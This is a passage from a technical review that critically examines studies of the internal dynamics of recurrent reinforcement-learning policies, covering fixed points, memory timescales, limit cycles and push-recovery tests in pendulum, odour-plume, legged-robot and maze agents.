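The pendulum's own equilibria are the other way round, with upright unstable and hanging stable. Hanging is stable only in the weak sense that small swings never grow, because Gym's pendulum has no friction to damp them. The reversal makes sense if the network's fixed points describe the task. On the podcast TalkRL (2024), Huang described the network's equilibrium as the state towards which the policy pushes the agent. The policy has to push the pendulum away from hanging and towards upright, which is the opposite of what gravity does.

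Some of this structure would exist almost regardless of what the network had learned. If states on a ring flow towards one point from both sides, they must separate somewhere else on the ring. The task is symmetric between left and right, so they would naturally separate directly opposite the target. The second fixed point is therefore weaker evidence that the network has learned the pendulum's physics than it first appears.

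The existence of a fixed point is even less informative, because an untrained network also has at least one when its input is constant. The tanh update then maps the cube of states between −1 and 1 continuously into itself, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such a map has a fixed point. A refinement of the theorem shows that the number of fixed points is odd, unless one of them has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. The single tanh unit in the previous section follows this rule, with three fixed points at one input and one at another.

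Huang and colleagues describe two fixed points. Because that number is even, either the network has at least one more, perhaps inside the ring, or the two belong to different inputs. They do not state which input they held constant during the search. This matters because a network that observes only the angle, and receives the reading for "upright" at every step, could easily settle into the hidden state for upright whether or not it can balance the pendulum.

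### What the network's stability implies for the pendulum

An auditor who mistook the network's fixed points for the pendulum's own would get the stability of both positions backwards. Treating the network's fixed points as fixed points of the closed loop gives the right answer for a policy that works, but would give the same answer for many policies that don't work.

With its input held constant, the memory of the policy that remembers one reading has a single eigenvalue of 0, the most stable value possible. At K = 10 and D = 2, the closed loop is stable. At K = 4 and D = 2, it has an eigenvalue of 1.02 and the pendulum falls, although the isolated memory is the same. Analyzing the trained networks in isolation also can't show whether the closed loop is stable, as was true of the two-variable machine. If the motor's wiring were reversed, the pendulum would no longer balance, but the fixed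 points of the isolated network would not change.

The auditor also needs to find the border between the starting states from which the closed loop brings the pendulum upright and those from which it doesn't. In continuous time, no continuous policy, with or without memory, can bring a pendulum upright from every starting state. The basin of an attracting fixed point can always shrink smoothly to a single point, but the pendulum's full set of states cannot, because it includes a full turn. Some starting states must therefore end elsewhere or stay balanced on the border. To locate them, the auditor needs the pendulum's velocity and the motor's limit as well as the hidden state.

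### The correlation with reward

The fixed point's position may still indicate how well a policy has learned. Over five training runs from different random starting weights, Huang and colleagues compared the stable fixed point's distance from its final position with the difference between the final and current reward. They report a statistically significant linear relationship but give no coefficient.

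This is weak evidence because both quantities are zero at the end of training by definition. Almost anything that drifts towards its final value during training will correlate with the reward still to be gained. For example, two unrelated quantities that decay exponentially with time constants of 20 and 40 updates correlate at 0.97 across 100 updates. The distance between a randomly chosen weight and its final value might correlate nearly as strongly as the fixed point does, but the paper doesn't compare them.

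The measure also depends on the fixed point's final position, which is known only after training. An auditor therefore cannot use it to detect that a finished policy has its fixed point in the wrong place. To do that, the auditor would need to measure the distance from the fixed point to the hidden state for upright, and compare many finished agents, including some that fail. The auditor could also shift the fixed point by changing the constant b and see whether the pendulum comes to rest at a tilt or falls. The paper reports neither test, nor any in which the pendulum or the hidden state was pushed.

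Five runs are also few for a claim about recurrent policies in general. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* that networks trained on the same task can perform similarly but have strikingly different internal solutions.

### How long the network remembers

The eigenvalues of the recurrent update also give an estimate of memory. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the trace of a past input shrinks to |λ|ᵗ of its original size after t steps. Setting this equal to e^(−t/τ) gives

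τ = 1/|ln|λ||,

the number of steps that the trace takes to fade to 37% of its size. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives a timescale of 1.4 steps, 0.9 gives 9.5 and 0.99 gives 99.5, which is about five seconds for the pendulum.

In the angle-only agents, the five longest timescales rose early in training and then fell. Huang and colleagues call this pattern "explore then compress". On their account, the agent first gathers information over a long period and then keeps only what the task needs. This fits the physics, because one earlier reading is enough to recover the velocity. But the timescales could also fall simply because training drives the units towards −1 or 1. The Jacobian of a tanh network is W_h with each row multiplied by 1 − h², where h is that unit's new activation. This factor shrinks as h approaches −1 or 1, so the timescales can fall even if the recurrent weights stay the same.

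Because the formula takes an outer absolute value, an auditor can't tell from the timescale alone whether a trace fades or grows. An eigenvalue of 1.01 gives a timescale of about 100 steps, almost the same as 0.99, although its trace grows. Huang and colleagues therefore apply the formula only to eigenvalues of modulus 1 or less.

A second problem is that the Jacobian changes as the hidden state moves. Suppose the Jacobian of a two-unit memory alternates between a matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) and another with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). Each matrix has only zero eigenvalues, so the formula gives a timescale of zero at every step. But their product has an eigenvalue of 4, so some deviations quadruple every two steps. To measure how long memory lasts while the hidden state is moving, one has to multiply the Jacobians along the state's path before taking eigenvalues.

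Even when the network's timescale is correct, the machine's recovery time can differ from it. The one-reading memory retains nothing after one step, but at K = 10 and D = 2 a disturbance to the pendulum takes 5.6 steps to fade to 37% of its initial size.

### An agent that follows odour plumes

A pendulum policy has one target, so it is natural to look for one attracting point. In *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023) studied a task in which the agent has to keep moving. A simulated insect flies through a two-dimensional arena, looking for the source of an odour that the wind carries in scattered puffs. At each step it receives three numbers, two for the wind relative to its body and one for the odour concentration, and chooses how fast to turn and fly forward. The policy again had 64 recurrent tanh units.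 The team trained 14 agents and analysed the best five.

The agents behaved in three ways, depending mainly on how recently they had detected the odour. While in regular contact with the plume, they moved quickly towards the source. After about half a second without odour, they made large, irregular movements across the wind. After a second or more, they were "lost" and flew in spirals or oscillations.

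Singh and colleagues found no fixed points in these networks. In four of the five agents, the hidden state moved through a funnel-like structure during tracking and around an approximate limit cycle when the agent was lost. By Brouwer's theorem, the networks must have fixed points at any constant input, so the search either missed them or did not cover the part of the state space where they lie. Even so, a list of fixed points would not have described what these agents do. Singh and colleagues judge existing fixed-point methods inapplicable to the structures they saw.

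The limit cycle seems worth auditing because the paper shows an unsuccessful episode in which the agent leaves the plume, its hidden state circles, and the agent finally flies out of the arena. The study did not trace the failure to the cycle, however, and agents also entered the lost behaviour during successful episodes, when the wind had shifted and they needed to find the edge of the plume again. The circling may even originate outside the network, because when the agent flies in a spiral, the wind direction relative to its body rotates with every turn, and this periodic input could drive the hidden state around a loop. Feeding the network a constant wind reading would show whether the cycle persists without that input.

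Training also left W_h with at least one real eigenvalue above 1 in all five agents. These eigenvalues do not imply runaway activity, because W_h is the Jacobian only where the units' activations are zero. For example, the single unit from the previous section has a recurrent weight of 1.5, but the slope at its attractor near 0.86 is only 0.39. Each agent's longest memory timescale was between 56.5 and 116.5 steps, or 2.3 to 4.7 seconds, while most timescales were under half a second. The timescale analysis averaged over three successful and three unsuccessful episodes, so it cannot show whether memory differed when an agent failed.

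A later study compared agents that succeeded with agents that failed. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, trained 15 agents on the plume task. The best five found the source in 20% to 65% of 200 test episodes, and the worst five never did. For each agent, the team fitted a model of the form

z(t+1) = A z(t) + B x(t),

where z is an expanded version of the hidden state, A describes how it evolves by itself and B describes how observations change it. They then rotated the fitted models into the best alignment and measured the remaining differences.

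The two groups differed clearly in B but not significantly in A. The successful agents responded to input in similar ways, while the failing agents' responses varied more from agent to agent. Observations also directly influenced more dimensions of the hidden state in the successful agents. An auditor who looked only at the internal dynamics would therefore have had little basis for distinguishing the agents that sometimes found the source from those that never did.

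The difference in B may partly result from failure. An agent that never gets near the source probably spends much of its time without odour, so its data contain little information about how its network would respond to odour. *InputDSA* acknowledges that the two parts are difficult to separate when the input depends on the state, as it does in any closed loop. But the weights are available, so one could directly calculate both groups' responses to identical observations.

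In a blog post about the work, also titled *InputDSA*, Huang and Rajan (2026) conclude that successful tracking relies on input-driven computation "rather than internal memory". The comparison does not support so strong a conclusion. With five agents per group, a non-significant difference in A does not show that the groups' internal dynamics are the same, and all ten agents could have had enough memory for the task. Singh and colleagues had tested memory more directly by training feedforward networks with 2 to 12 steps of past observations. These networks performed better with longer histories when the wind changed direction, and the recurrent networks generally did better still.

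## A simulated quadruped with a recurrent walking policy

The pendulum study described a policy's fixed points but didn't test how the policy coped with a disturbance. In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Eugene Rush and three colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder did both for a simulated four-legged robot. They compared a policy that withstood hard pushes with one that didn't, and found that the second had more than twice as many fixed points. If that relation held in general, an auditor could judge a walking robot's robustness from its network weights without simulating falls.

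### The robot, its memory and the training window

The robot is the simulated ANYmal that Rush and colleagues had used to measure tangling. Every 20 milliseconds, its policy outputs torques for 12 joints, three on each leg. The policy receives 36 numbers: the body's velocity, rotation rate and orientation, the user's commanded velocity, and the angle and speed of each joint. Another 140 readings describe the ground beneath the robot, but the team left them out of the 2023 analysis because the robot walked on a flat surface. The reward depended mainly on how closely the robot followed the commanded velocity, with penalties for knee collisions and abrupt changes in torque, among other things.

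The observation passes through two ordinary layers, of 512 and 256 units, and then reaches 128 long short-term memory cells. Each cell carries forward two numbers, its content c and its output y:

c(t+1) = α c(t) + β g

y(t+1) = γ tanh(c(t+1)).

Here g is new content, and α, β and γ are gates between 0 and 1 that set how much old content the cell keeps, how much new content it adds and how much it outputs. The network recomputes g and the gates at every step from the current observation and the previous outputs of all the cells. The policy's hidden state has 256 numbers, the content and output of each of the 128 cells. A final layer turns the 128 new outputs into torques. Because the gates depend on the current observation, the torques would still respond to the sensors even if someone froze the whole hidden state.

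The two recurrent policies differed in how the team trained this memory. The training algorithm calculates how a change in the weights would have altered later actions through the hidden state. This calculation is prone to numerical problems over long runs, so programmers usually cut it off after a fixed number of steps, here called the training window. The team used windows of 4 and 16 steps, or 80 and 320 milliseconds, both shorter than the gait cycle of about 435 milliseconds at 2 metres per second. The hidden state carries on past the end of the window, so a policy trained with a short window can still remember for longer, but the training signal doesn't directly reward it for doing so.

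### Recovery from sideways pushes

The team trained a policy with each window and a feedforward policy for comparison. They trained each kind with and without random pushes, which made six policies. The simulator then pushed the robot sideways as it walked forward, using 17 forces from −4 to 4 times body weight, each for 100 or 200 milliseconds. With 100 robots for every combination of policy, force and duration, this came to 20,400 trials.

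Among the policies trained without pushes, the feedforward one recovered best. Training with pushes helped the 4-step policy a little and the 16-step policy a lot. After that training, the 4-step policy reliably withstood forces from −2.5 to 1.5 times body weight, and the 16-step policy from −3.5 to 3 times. The 16-step policy was then the most robust of all, but the 4-step policy still did worse than the feedforward one.

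This ranking limits what fixed points can explain. A feedforward policy has no hidden state, so it has no fixed points to count, yet it beat at least one recurrent policy under both kinds of training. One reason may be that the observation includes the body's velocity, taken straight from the simulator, so this robot doesn't need memory to infer it, unlike the angle-only pendulum agents.

The sensors do not measure the push itself or the accelerations it causes. The team suggest that the 16-step policy may encode these accelerations for the full 100 milliseconds of a push, which outlasts the shorter training window but not the longer one. They illustrate this with one typical trial per policy and acknowledge that the claim needs further analysis of what the hidden state encodes.

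### Three fixed points and seven

The team set all sensory input to zero and searched for fixed points from random hidden states. The 16-step policy had three fixed points, all near the centre of the loop that its hidden state traces during walking. Two were attractors, and the third was a saddle between them with one unstable direction, which pointed towards the attractors. The 4-step policy had seven fixed points: two attractors, four saddles and one marginally stable point, which neither clearly attracts nor clearly repels. Its attractors were further from the centre of the loop.

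The team also commanded both robots to stand in place. The 16-step robot balanced without moving its feet, while the 4-step robot kept stepping on the spot. They attribute the stepping to the more complex set of fixed points.

That explanation is incomplete, because the memory stops changing at a fixed point, and stepping is a cycle. If the sensor readings stayed at zero, the memory had a constant input, and continued stepping would require a limit cycle in the network itself, which a search for fixed points can't find. If the readings changed as the legs moved, the stepping was a property of the closed loop, and fixed points found at zero input don't describe it. The team note that constant bias terms in the earlier layers still feed the memory when every sensor reads zero, and they expect that both robots would stand still if trained without them. But a constant signal can't make the legs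 alternate by itself; it can only change which fixed points and cycles the memory has.

The location of the three fixed points may be more informative than their number. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained networks to produce a sine wave from a constant input. Each network had one slightly unstable fixed point in the middle of each oscillation, so nearby activity spiralled outwards and the network generated its own rhythm. The 16-step walking policy has two attractors in the middle of its loop. With zero input, its hidden state spirals inwards to them, so it can't start a rhythm from a state near the centre. The rhythm of walking probably depends on the changing signals from the legs, although a constant input typical of walking could still make the hidden state oscillate.

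An auditor can partly check whether such a list of fixed points is complete. The previous section noted that a bounded memory normally has an odd number of fixed points, and both three and seven are odd. By the same theorem, if each fixed point scores +1 when it has an even number of real eigenvalues above 1 and −1 when it has an odd number, the scores must add up to 1. The 16-step policy passes, because its two attractors score +1 each and its saddle, with one such eigenvalue, scores −1. For the 4-step policy, the two attractors contribute +2 and the marginal point contributes +1 or −1, so the total would be negative if all four saddles scored −1. Either at least one saddle has an even number of real eigenvalues above 1 or the search missed a fixed point. The marginal point could also be a slow point that met the search tolerance without being a fixed point.

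### Nudging the hidden state

The team studied the memory without the robot when searching for fixed points. In another experiment, they kept the robot walking at 2 metres per second and altered the policy's hidden state directly, much as O'Shea and colleagues had disturbed motor cortex in monkeys. They nudged the hidden state along its principal components, the directions in which it varies most during walking.

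The effect of a nudge along the first component depended on its timing. When the hidden state was already moving in that direction, the nudge shifted it along its loop, and the gait's timing stayed shifted afterwards. When the hidden state was moving at right angles to the nudge, it was pushed off the loop, but the deviation faded within half a gait cycle without disrupting the gait. A nudge along the fourth component, which the team tried at only one moment, had little effect. *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* (2024), a follow-up paper by the same four authors, describes these responses as the results of three single trials, and the robot kept walking in all three.

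Any stable limit cycle responds in roughly this way, so the two responses confirm the cycle but don't show how large a disturbance it can recover from.

The lasting shift does reveal something that a push to the robot's body could not. Suppose that the memory and the legs each have a phase in the gait cycle. The sensors pull the memory's phase towards that of the legs with strength p, and the torques pull the legs' phase towards that of the memory with strength q. If someone advances only the memory by a small amount δ, the two phases settle at a shared advance of

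δ q / (p + q).

The advance disappears if the memory only follows the legs (q = 0) and remains in full if the memory drives the legs without responding to the sensors (p = 0). In the experiment, some of the advance remained, so the memory appears to influence the timing of the legs. One trial shows only that the remaining fraction was probably above zero, but an auditor could measure it over many nudges to estimate how far the memory leads the legs. The result partly answers a doubt about the earlier tangling study, in which the hidden state returned to its loop after a push but might only have been following the body. Li and colleagues likewise found that hidden states usually returned to the same cycle after a nudge in mazes and video games.

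The team take the contrast between the first and fourth components as evidence that the dynamics that matter occupy only a few dimensions, which they see as a further resemblance to monkeys. A simpler explanation is that the hidden state was moving nearly at right angles to the nudge along the fourth component. They timed that nudge to coincide with movement along the fourth component, judging from a plot of the first component against the fourth. At such a moment, the first component is at a turning point, and on a roughly circular loop the second component is then changing fastest, so the hidden state was moving mostly along the second component. The nudge may therefore have produced little response for the same reason as the badly timed nudge along the first component.

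### Walking without memory

The most drastic intervention is to erase the hidden state by setting it to zero. *A Population-Level Analysis* states in its abstract that fragile robots kept walking after this reset, and interprets the result as a sign of weaker recurrence and heavier reliance on the sensors. The paper gives no figures for this test.

In the follow-up, however, the team held every recurrent value at its average over a gait cycle, and the robots still walked, although they slowed to 1.6 metres per second. The other tests in that set used the most robust policy in the paper. If this test did too, the ability to walk without memory is not a sign of fragility.

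A humanoid gave the opposite result. In *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a network of 3,609 recurrent units that controls a simulated Unitree G1. They counted a run as successful if the robot stayed up for 12 seconds and covered at least 70% of the commanded distance. The robot succeeded in 19 of 21 conditions with the network's memory intact, but failed in all 21, each time within 1.3 seconds, when they reset the hidden state to zero before every step.

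The quadruped observes its velocity directly. The humanoid observes its joint positions, joint velocities and body rotation rate, but not its forward or sideways velocity. Its policy may have to use memory to estimate that velocity, as the angle-only pendulum agents did.

The reset to zero removes information, but it also weakens the signals to the joints, and would do so even if the robot needed no memory of the past. Each unit in the humanoid's network moves only 15% to 71% of the way towards its new value at each step, depending on the unit, and a unit that restarts from zero every time never gets further than that. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their intervention removes the carried state and the recurrent interaction together. A reset to the cycle average would have kept the signals closer to their usual strength.

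### Four training regimes

The 2024 study kept the training window at 16 steps and varied the training conditions. One policy trained on flat ground and another on mixed terrain, including slopes of up to 20 degrees and stairs with steps of up to 20 centimetres. Two more policies trained on the same kinds of ground with random pushes added. After training, the team pushed robots sideways for 80 milliseconds as they walked on flat ground, varying the force and the moment in the gait cycle. They counted how many of 100 robots recovered in each case.

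For pushes of 3.5 times body weight, Rush et al. (2024) report these recovery rates, averaged over the gait cycle:

| Training ground | No pushes in training | Random pushes in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 0% | 0% |
| Mixed terrain | 3.6% | 54.1% |

At lower forces, training on mixed terrain alone made a large difference. At twice body weight, the policy trained on mixed terrain without pushes recovered in 91.0% of trials, compared with 0.05% for the policy trained on flat ground without pushes. At three times body weight, adding pushes to the terrain training raised the recovery rate from 21.0% to 76.1%. Adding pushes to the flat-ground training didn't help, and recovery rates may have fallen slightly.

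The team conclude that robots learn to recover mainly by losing their balance on difficult ground. They note that the training pushes never exceeded 0.24 times body weight along any axis, while the test pushes reached 3.5 times. Comparing only the forces exaggerates the gap, because the training pushes lasted longer. Each had a 2% chance of ending at each step, so it lasted one second on average. A sideways push of 0.24 times body weight for one second delivers almost as much momentum as one of 3.5 times body weight for 80 milliseconds (0.24 against 0.28 body-weight seconds). The two are far from equivalent, because the robot can step and brace during the longer push, but the policy did have some experience of disturbances on that scale. The table also shows that training on terrain without pushes was not enough at the highest force.

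### A push 200 milliseconds later

The most useful result for an audit is that recovery depends on when in the gait cycle the push comes, which an average over the cycle would hide. The policy trained with terrain and pushes recovered in 98% of trials when the push came just after the left front and right hind feet landed, but in 5% when it came 200 milliseconds later.

The 54.1% in the table combines moments when the robot almost always recovers with moments when it almost always falls, so it is not the robot's chance of surviving any given push. The same push carries the closed loop to different states depending on where it starts on the limit cycle, and some of those states lie outside the basin of attraction of walking. A map of recovery rates by force and timing effectively shows one slice through that basin. An auditor who always pushed the robot at footfall could greatly overestimate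 its robustness.

Much of the difference could come from the direction of the push. At 2 metres per second, 200 milliseconds is 46% of a gait cycle. In a symmetrical trot, the other diagonal pair of feet lands halfway through the cycle, when the robot's posture mirrors its posture at the start. A push to the right then is equivalent to a push to the left at the start. If this policy's gait is close to symmetrical, pushes from the other side should show nearly the opposite pattern, with poor recovery at the start of the cycle and good recovery halfway through. This may also help explain the lopsided tolerances in the 2023 study. A fair test would include pushes in both directions throughout the cycle.

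Physical timing also matters for interpreting the network. All four policies walked with a repeating gait, but we can infer little from the hidden state's return to a smooth loop about whether the correct leg will be in the right place at the next push.

### The hip reflex

In filmed trials, the sturdiest policy recovered from a push of 3.5 times body weight by swinging the robot's right hind leg rapidly outwards, so that the foot landed far enough to the side to stop the fall. The hip reached an angle of about 150 degrees. The policy trained on terrain but without pushes moved the same leg, but the hip stopped at around 100 degrees and the robot rolled onto its side. People who are pushed sideways while walking also take a wider next step. *Neural Basis of Locomotion in Legged Robots* (2024), Rush's doctoral thesis, reports the outward leg swing in several robot bodies and in both the front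 and hind legs.

To find out what produces the reflex, the team disabled parts of the network while pushing the robot. They mainly froze neurons at their average activation over a normal gait cycle, which removes a neuron's moment-to-moment signal but keeps its usual level. Setting a neuron to zero could disrupt the network much more. If a neuron's activation varies between 0.6 and 0.8, freezing it at 0.7 changes it by at most 0.1, but the rest of the network may never have received a zero from it. When the team froze every recurrent value at its average, the hidden state stayed at the centre of its usual loop.

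They also replaced individual sensor readings, some with averages and some with zero. The standard test was a push of 3.5 times body weight at the start of the gait cycle, the moment when the intact policy recovers almost every time. The sensors proved essential:

| Disabled reading | Recovery rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100% |
| Sideways velocity | 0% |
| Joint angles | 0% |
| Roll rate | 12% |
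| Roll angle | 55% |
| Depth of the ground | 60% |
| Joint velocities | 79% |
| Pitch rate | 99% |
| Turning rate | 100% |

A sideways knock most directly changes the robot's sideways velocity and roll readings. Consistent with this, calculations of each sensor's influence on the hip showed that sideways velocity helped start the swing and roll angle contributed later. Much of the reflex is therefore immediate feedback and would not show up in a study of the hidden state's own dynamics.

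Replacing a reading can also create a new failure. When the team set the forward velocity reading to zero, the robot sped up during ordinary walking because the reading never rose to meet the commanded speed. They describe it accelerating until it fell. The replacement changed the feedback loop through the body but not the network's weights or its memory update.

### The neurons that mattered

To estimate how much each neuron contributed to the hip torque at a given moment, the team multiplied the neuron's activation by the gradient of the torque with respect to that activation. After a push, four of the 128 cell outputs departed most from their normal contributions. Freezing those four reduced recovery from 100% to 42%. Because these outputs feed the motors directly, this result shows which pathway carries the response, but not how long the network retains information about the push.

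The content that the cells carry from one step to the next is closer to memory in the usual sense. Freezing the neurons selected using gradients did little more harm here than freezing random ones. The team therefore ran 400 trials in parallel, freezing eight more randomly chosen neurons at a time in each until all 128 were frozen. They compared the recovery rate when a given neuron was frozen with the rate when it wasn't, and identified seven frozen cells that failed recoveries had in common. Freezing the contents of just those seven cells reduced recovery from 100% to 3%. Random sets had to include nearly all 128 cells before recovery fell that low.

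This is the strongest evidence in either study that memory matters for robustness. The robot can walk with its whole hidden state frozen, but it rarely recovers from a hard push when seven particular cells are frozen. The experiment also avoids a problem with the artificial-muscle arm in the motor cortex section, where the selected units may have mattered only because they were the most active. Here the team selected the cells by their effect on recovery, then confirmed that effect by freezing them together.

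Only two of the seven also appeared in the gradient analysis of the hip. The other five must support recovery in some other way, perhaps by coordinating the remaining legs. Freezing seven cells while the others keep changing may also produce combinations that never occurred in training, which would cause harm unrelated to what those cells normally store. Replaying the cells' activity from an undisturbed walk would help check this, because it would withhold information about the push while keeping their normal rhythm.

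### Do more fixed points mean a fragile policy?

None of the recovery results in the 2024 study depends on fixed points. The claim that fixed points indicate robustness comes from the 2023 comparison of the 4-step and 16-step policies, and it is weak for several reasons.

The comparison appears to rest on one network for each window. If the number of fixed points were unrelated to robustness, the more fragile of two networks would still have more of them half the time, ignoring ties. Huang and colleagues' warning about differing internal solutions, based on 3,400 networks and four tasks, also applies here. The 2026 study *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* is a closer parallel. In it, one rhythm stayed largely independent of the others across training runs, but the relations among the faster rhythms varied, so a single run could not have shown which features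 were reliable.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues, however, trained 2,880 networks for each of three tasks, varying the architecture, size and random starting weights. In a task that required the networks to remember three binary values, fewer than 10% had a different number of fixed points from the most common one. That task largely determines the number, because a network needs a separate stable state for each of the eight combinations of values, whereas walking doesn't require any particular number of fixed points at zero input. Rush and colleagues found nearly identical loops in the hidden states of independently trained walking policies. This shows that the loops are reproducible, but not whether the fixed points are.

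According to the abstract of Rush's thesis, the arrangement of fixed points becomes increasingly complex with training time. Longer training normally improves a policy, at least up to a point. More fixed points could therefore accompany improvement in one comparison and fragility in another, and an auditor who looked at a single network would not know which applied.

Using zero input is another weakness, because the fixed points could differ at other inputs. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) also uses zero, but for a network that reads text, zero naturally represents the absence of a word. Maheswaranathan and colleagues set inputs that change over time to zero but kept constant commands at the values used in the task. A robot walking at 2 metres per second never receives zero for every sensor and command at once. Its hidden state also uses different dimensions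 for different commands. The overlap between these dimensions, which would be 1 if they were identical, averaged 0.40 when the direction of turning was reversed and was 0.24 when forward motion was reversed. Fixed points found at a single unusual input may therefore have little bearing on any of these gaits.

Finally, the training window changed along with robustness, and it could affect both robustness and the fixed points even if neither affects the other. For example, it could affect the critic, a second network that estimates future reward and guides training. This robot's critic is also recurrent and was trained with the same window. *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* (2024) found that cutting off gradients early made recurrent estimates of future reward worse, and that longer windows always outperformed shorter ones in its experiments. A policy that learned from a poorer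 critic could be less robust for reasons unrelated to its saddles. Measuring tangling did not reveal the problem either, since the smooth, untangled loops in the earlier study came from a policy that Rush and colleagues had trained with a window of four steps.

### Separating the explanations

The easiest test would use the four policies from 2024, whose code and data are public. They share a training window and an architecture, but at the highest force their recovery rates range from 0% to 54.1%. If saddles cause fragility, the two flat-ground policies should have clearly more of them than the policy trained with terrain and pushes. Four networks could not settle the question, but finding fewer saddles in the flat-ground policies would count heavily against the idea.

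A proper experiment would vary the window and the training regime independently and train many networks for each combination. Four windows, training with and without pushes, and ten random starts per combination would make 80 policies. The sturdiest 2024 policy took just under 11 hours to train on one graphics card, so training all 80 would take about 36 days on one such card, or less than two days on twenty. Ten starts is a reasonable minimum. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% confidence interval for the average score was about ±90% of the average with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With ten runs, it was still about ±30% on the hardest tasks.

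For each policy, the team would measure recovery across the whole gait cycle and in both directions. They would also count the fixed points at several constant inputs, including zero, the readings of a standing robot and the average readings during walking. They would then compare policies with the same window and training regime. If those with more saddles still fall more often, the fixed points help predict falls even when the training settings are known. If the relation appears only when the team pools policies with different windows, the window probably explains it. With 80 policies in eight groups, a within-group correlation of about 0.23 would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

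Even a reliable correlation would not show that the fixed points affect recovery. To test that, one could retrain a policy slightly so that it gains or loses saddles at zero input while producing the same torques on recorded walks and recoveries. This should be feasible because the network never receives zero input while the robot walks, so retraining is free to change its behaviour there. If the robot recovered from pushes as well with the altered policy as with the original, the saddles would be a by-product of training. If it fell more often, they would be part of the recovery mechanism, and counting them would be a sensible way to screen policies before testing them.

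## Recurrent agents in mazes and video games

Rush and colleagues nudged the quadruped's memory forward along its loop, and the gait stayed shifted in time. Li and colleagues make a much broader claim, that trained recurrent policies settle into stable limit cycles across tasks, training methods and network designs. Their tasks are mazes and games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new game levels automatically. They trained some policies with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, and others with evolution strategies, which change the weights at random and favour the changes that score well. The networks were plain recurrent networks, gated recurrent units (GRUs) and Mamba, a newer design with a simpler memory update.

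If the claim also held for robots, an auditor would know in advance what kind of attractor to look for in any recurrent policy.

### A restart that keeps the memory

Each maze is a 10-by-10 grid in which every cell has a 30% chance of being an obstacle. The agent sees only the 3-by-3 block of cells around it, and it stays in the same maze for several episodes. When it reaches the goal, the program returns it to the start but does not reset its hidden state. The training score depends only on the length of the last route, so the agent benefits from exploring first and then using what it remembers. The Procgen agents see colour images of 64 by 64 pixels and play each level two to five times, and they also keep their memory between attempts.

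The closed loop here has the joint state (s, h), where s is the state of the maze or game and h is the agent's hidden state. The rule that updates s includes the restart, which sends the agent from the goal back to the start. If the agent takes the same route in every episode and h returns to the same value at each restart, the joint state traces a closed orbit one episode long.

An agent that has solved its maze would settle into a limit cycle almost automatically. The best route is the same every time, so the observations repeat, and a memory that gradually forgets its past has to repeat with them. For example, if x repeats the pattern 1, 0, 0, 0, the memory of the two-variable machine, h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) + x(t), settles into the cycle 1.07, 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 from any starting value, without being trained to do so.

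A failing policy can also produce a cycle. According to the pseudocode for maze training (the accompanying description differs), running out of time clears the hidden state as well as moving the agent. An agent that always takes its top-ranked action would then repeat the failed episode exactly, and this orbit is stable because each restart erases any deviation. *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (2021), an early version of the plume-tracking study, also links the limit cycle to the "lost" behaviour. An auditor therefore can't determine whether a policy works just by finding a cycle.

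### The finite-time Lyapunov indicator

Li and colleagues measure stability with the finite-time exponent described in the first section, which they call an indicator. If d is the gap between two runs of the joint system, the indicator is

Λ = (1/N) Σ ln[d(t+1)/d(t)] = (1/N) ln[d(N)/d(0)], with N = 1,000 steps.

The values for trained policies centred below zero, unlike those for networks with random weights. Over 1,000 steps, a gap that fluctuates by a factor of ten without any trend can produce values between −0.0023 and 0.0023. A value of −0.1 would therefore be clear evidence of convergence, but −0.002 would not.

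The comparison with random networks mixes the effect of training on the agent's memory with the effect of solving the maze. An untrained agent seldom reaches the goal, so it seldom gets the restarts that bring two runs back together. Replaying a trained agent's observations to an untrained network would separate the two effects.

For the Mamba policies, a converging memory isn't evidence of training at all. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, classify recurrent networks by whether the old hidden state enters the update in a straight-line way. Mamba's update has this form:

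h(t+1) = A(o) h(t) + b(o).

If two copies of a block with the update h(t+1) = A(o) h(t) + b(o) receive the same observations o, b cancels and the gap d between their hidden states follows d(t+1) = A(o) d(t), regardless of h. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024) proves that the largest Lyapunov exponent of any such block is zero or negative, whatever its weights. GRUs have no such guarantee because their gates depend on the hidden state, so a negative exponent is more informative for a trained GRU.

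### What a negative exponent says about timing

In continuous time, a freely running cycle always has one Lyapunov exponent equal to zero, because a nudge along the orbit shifts the timing and neither grows nor shrinks on average. ChaosBook's *Cycle stability* derives this for any periodic orbit of a smooth flow. In a numerical example from Venturi's *Lyapunov exponents*, a self-sustaining electrical oscillator has exponents of 0.0003 and −1.06, where the first is zero up to numerical error.

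Comparing two runs of a system measures its largest Lyapunov exponent, because the component of the gap between them that shrinks most slowly eventually dominates. If that exponent is clearly negative, no direction is neutral, so a shift in timing cannot persist and something must be correcting it.

In the mazes, the restart is the obvious candidate. It puts the agent in the same cell every time, so if both runs reach the goal on the same step, any difference between their positions disappears. The negative values are expected if the memory is locked to the restarts, and they are evidence against a free-running internal rhythm.

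Negative exponents alone don't quite prove that the agent's cycle is locked to the restarts, because time in a maze comes in whole steps. An agent can be one move ahead but not a hundredth of a move ahead, so it can't receive the small forward nudge that would persist in continuous time. A cycle in discrete time can therefore have all negative exponents even without restarts.

Discrete actions cause a further problem. If the agent always takes its top-ranked action, a small enough nudge to its memory changes no action and therefore nothing in the maze. Observations are then identical in both runs, so the indicator measures only how fast the nudge fades from memory under a replayed input, even though Li and colleagues define it on the joint state. On a robot, even the smallest change in memory changes a torque and therefore how the body moves.

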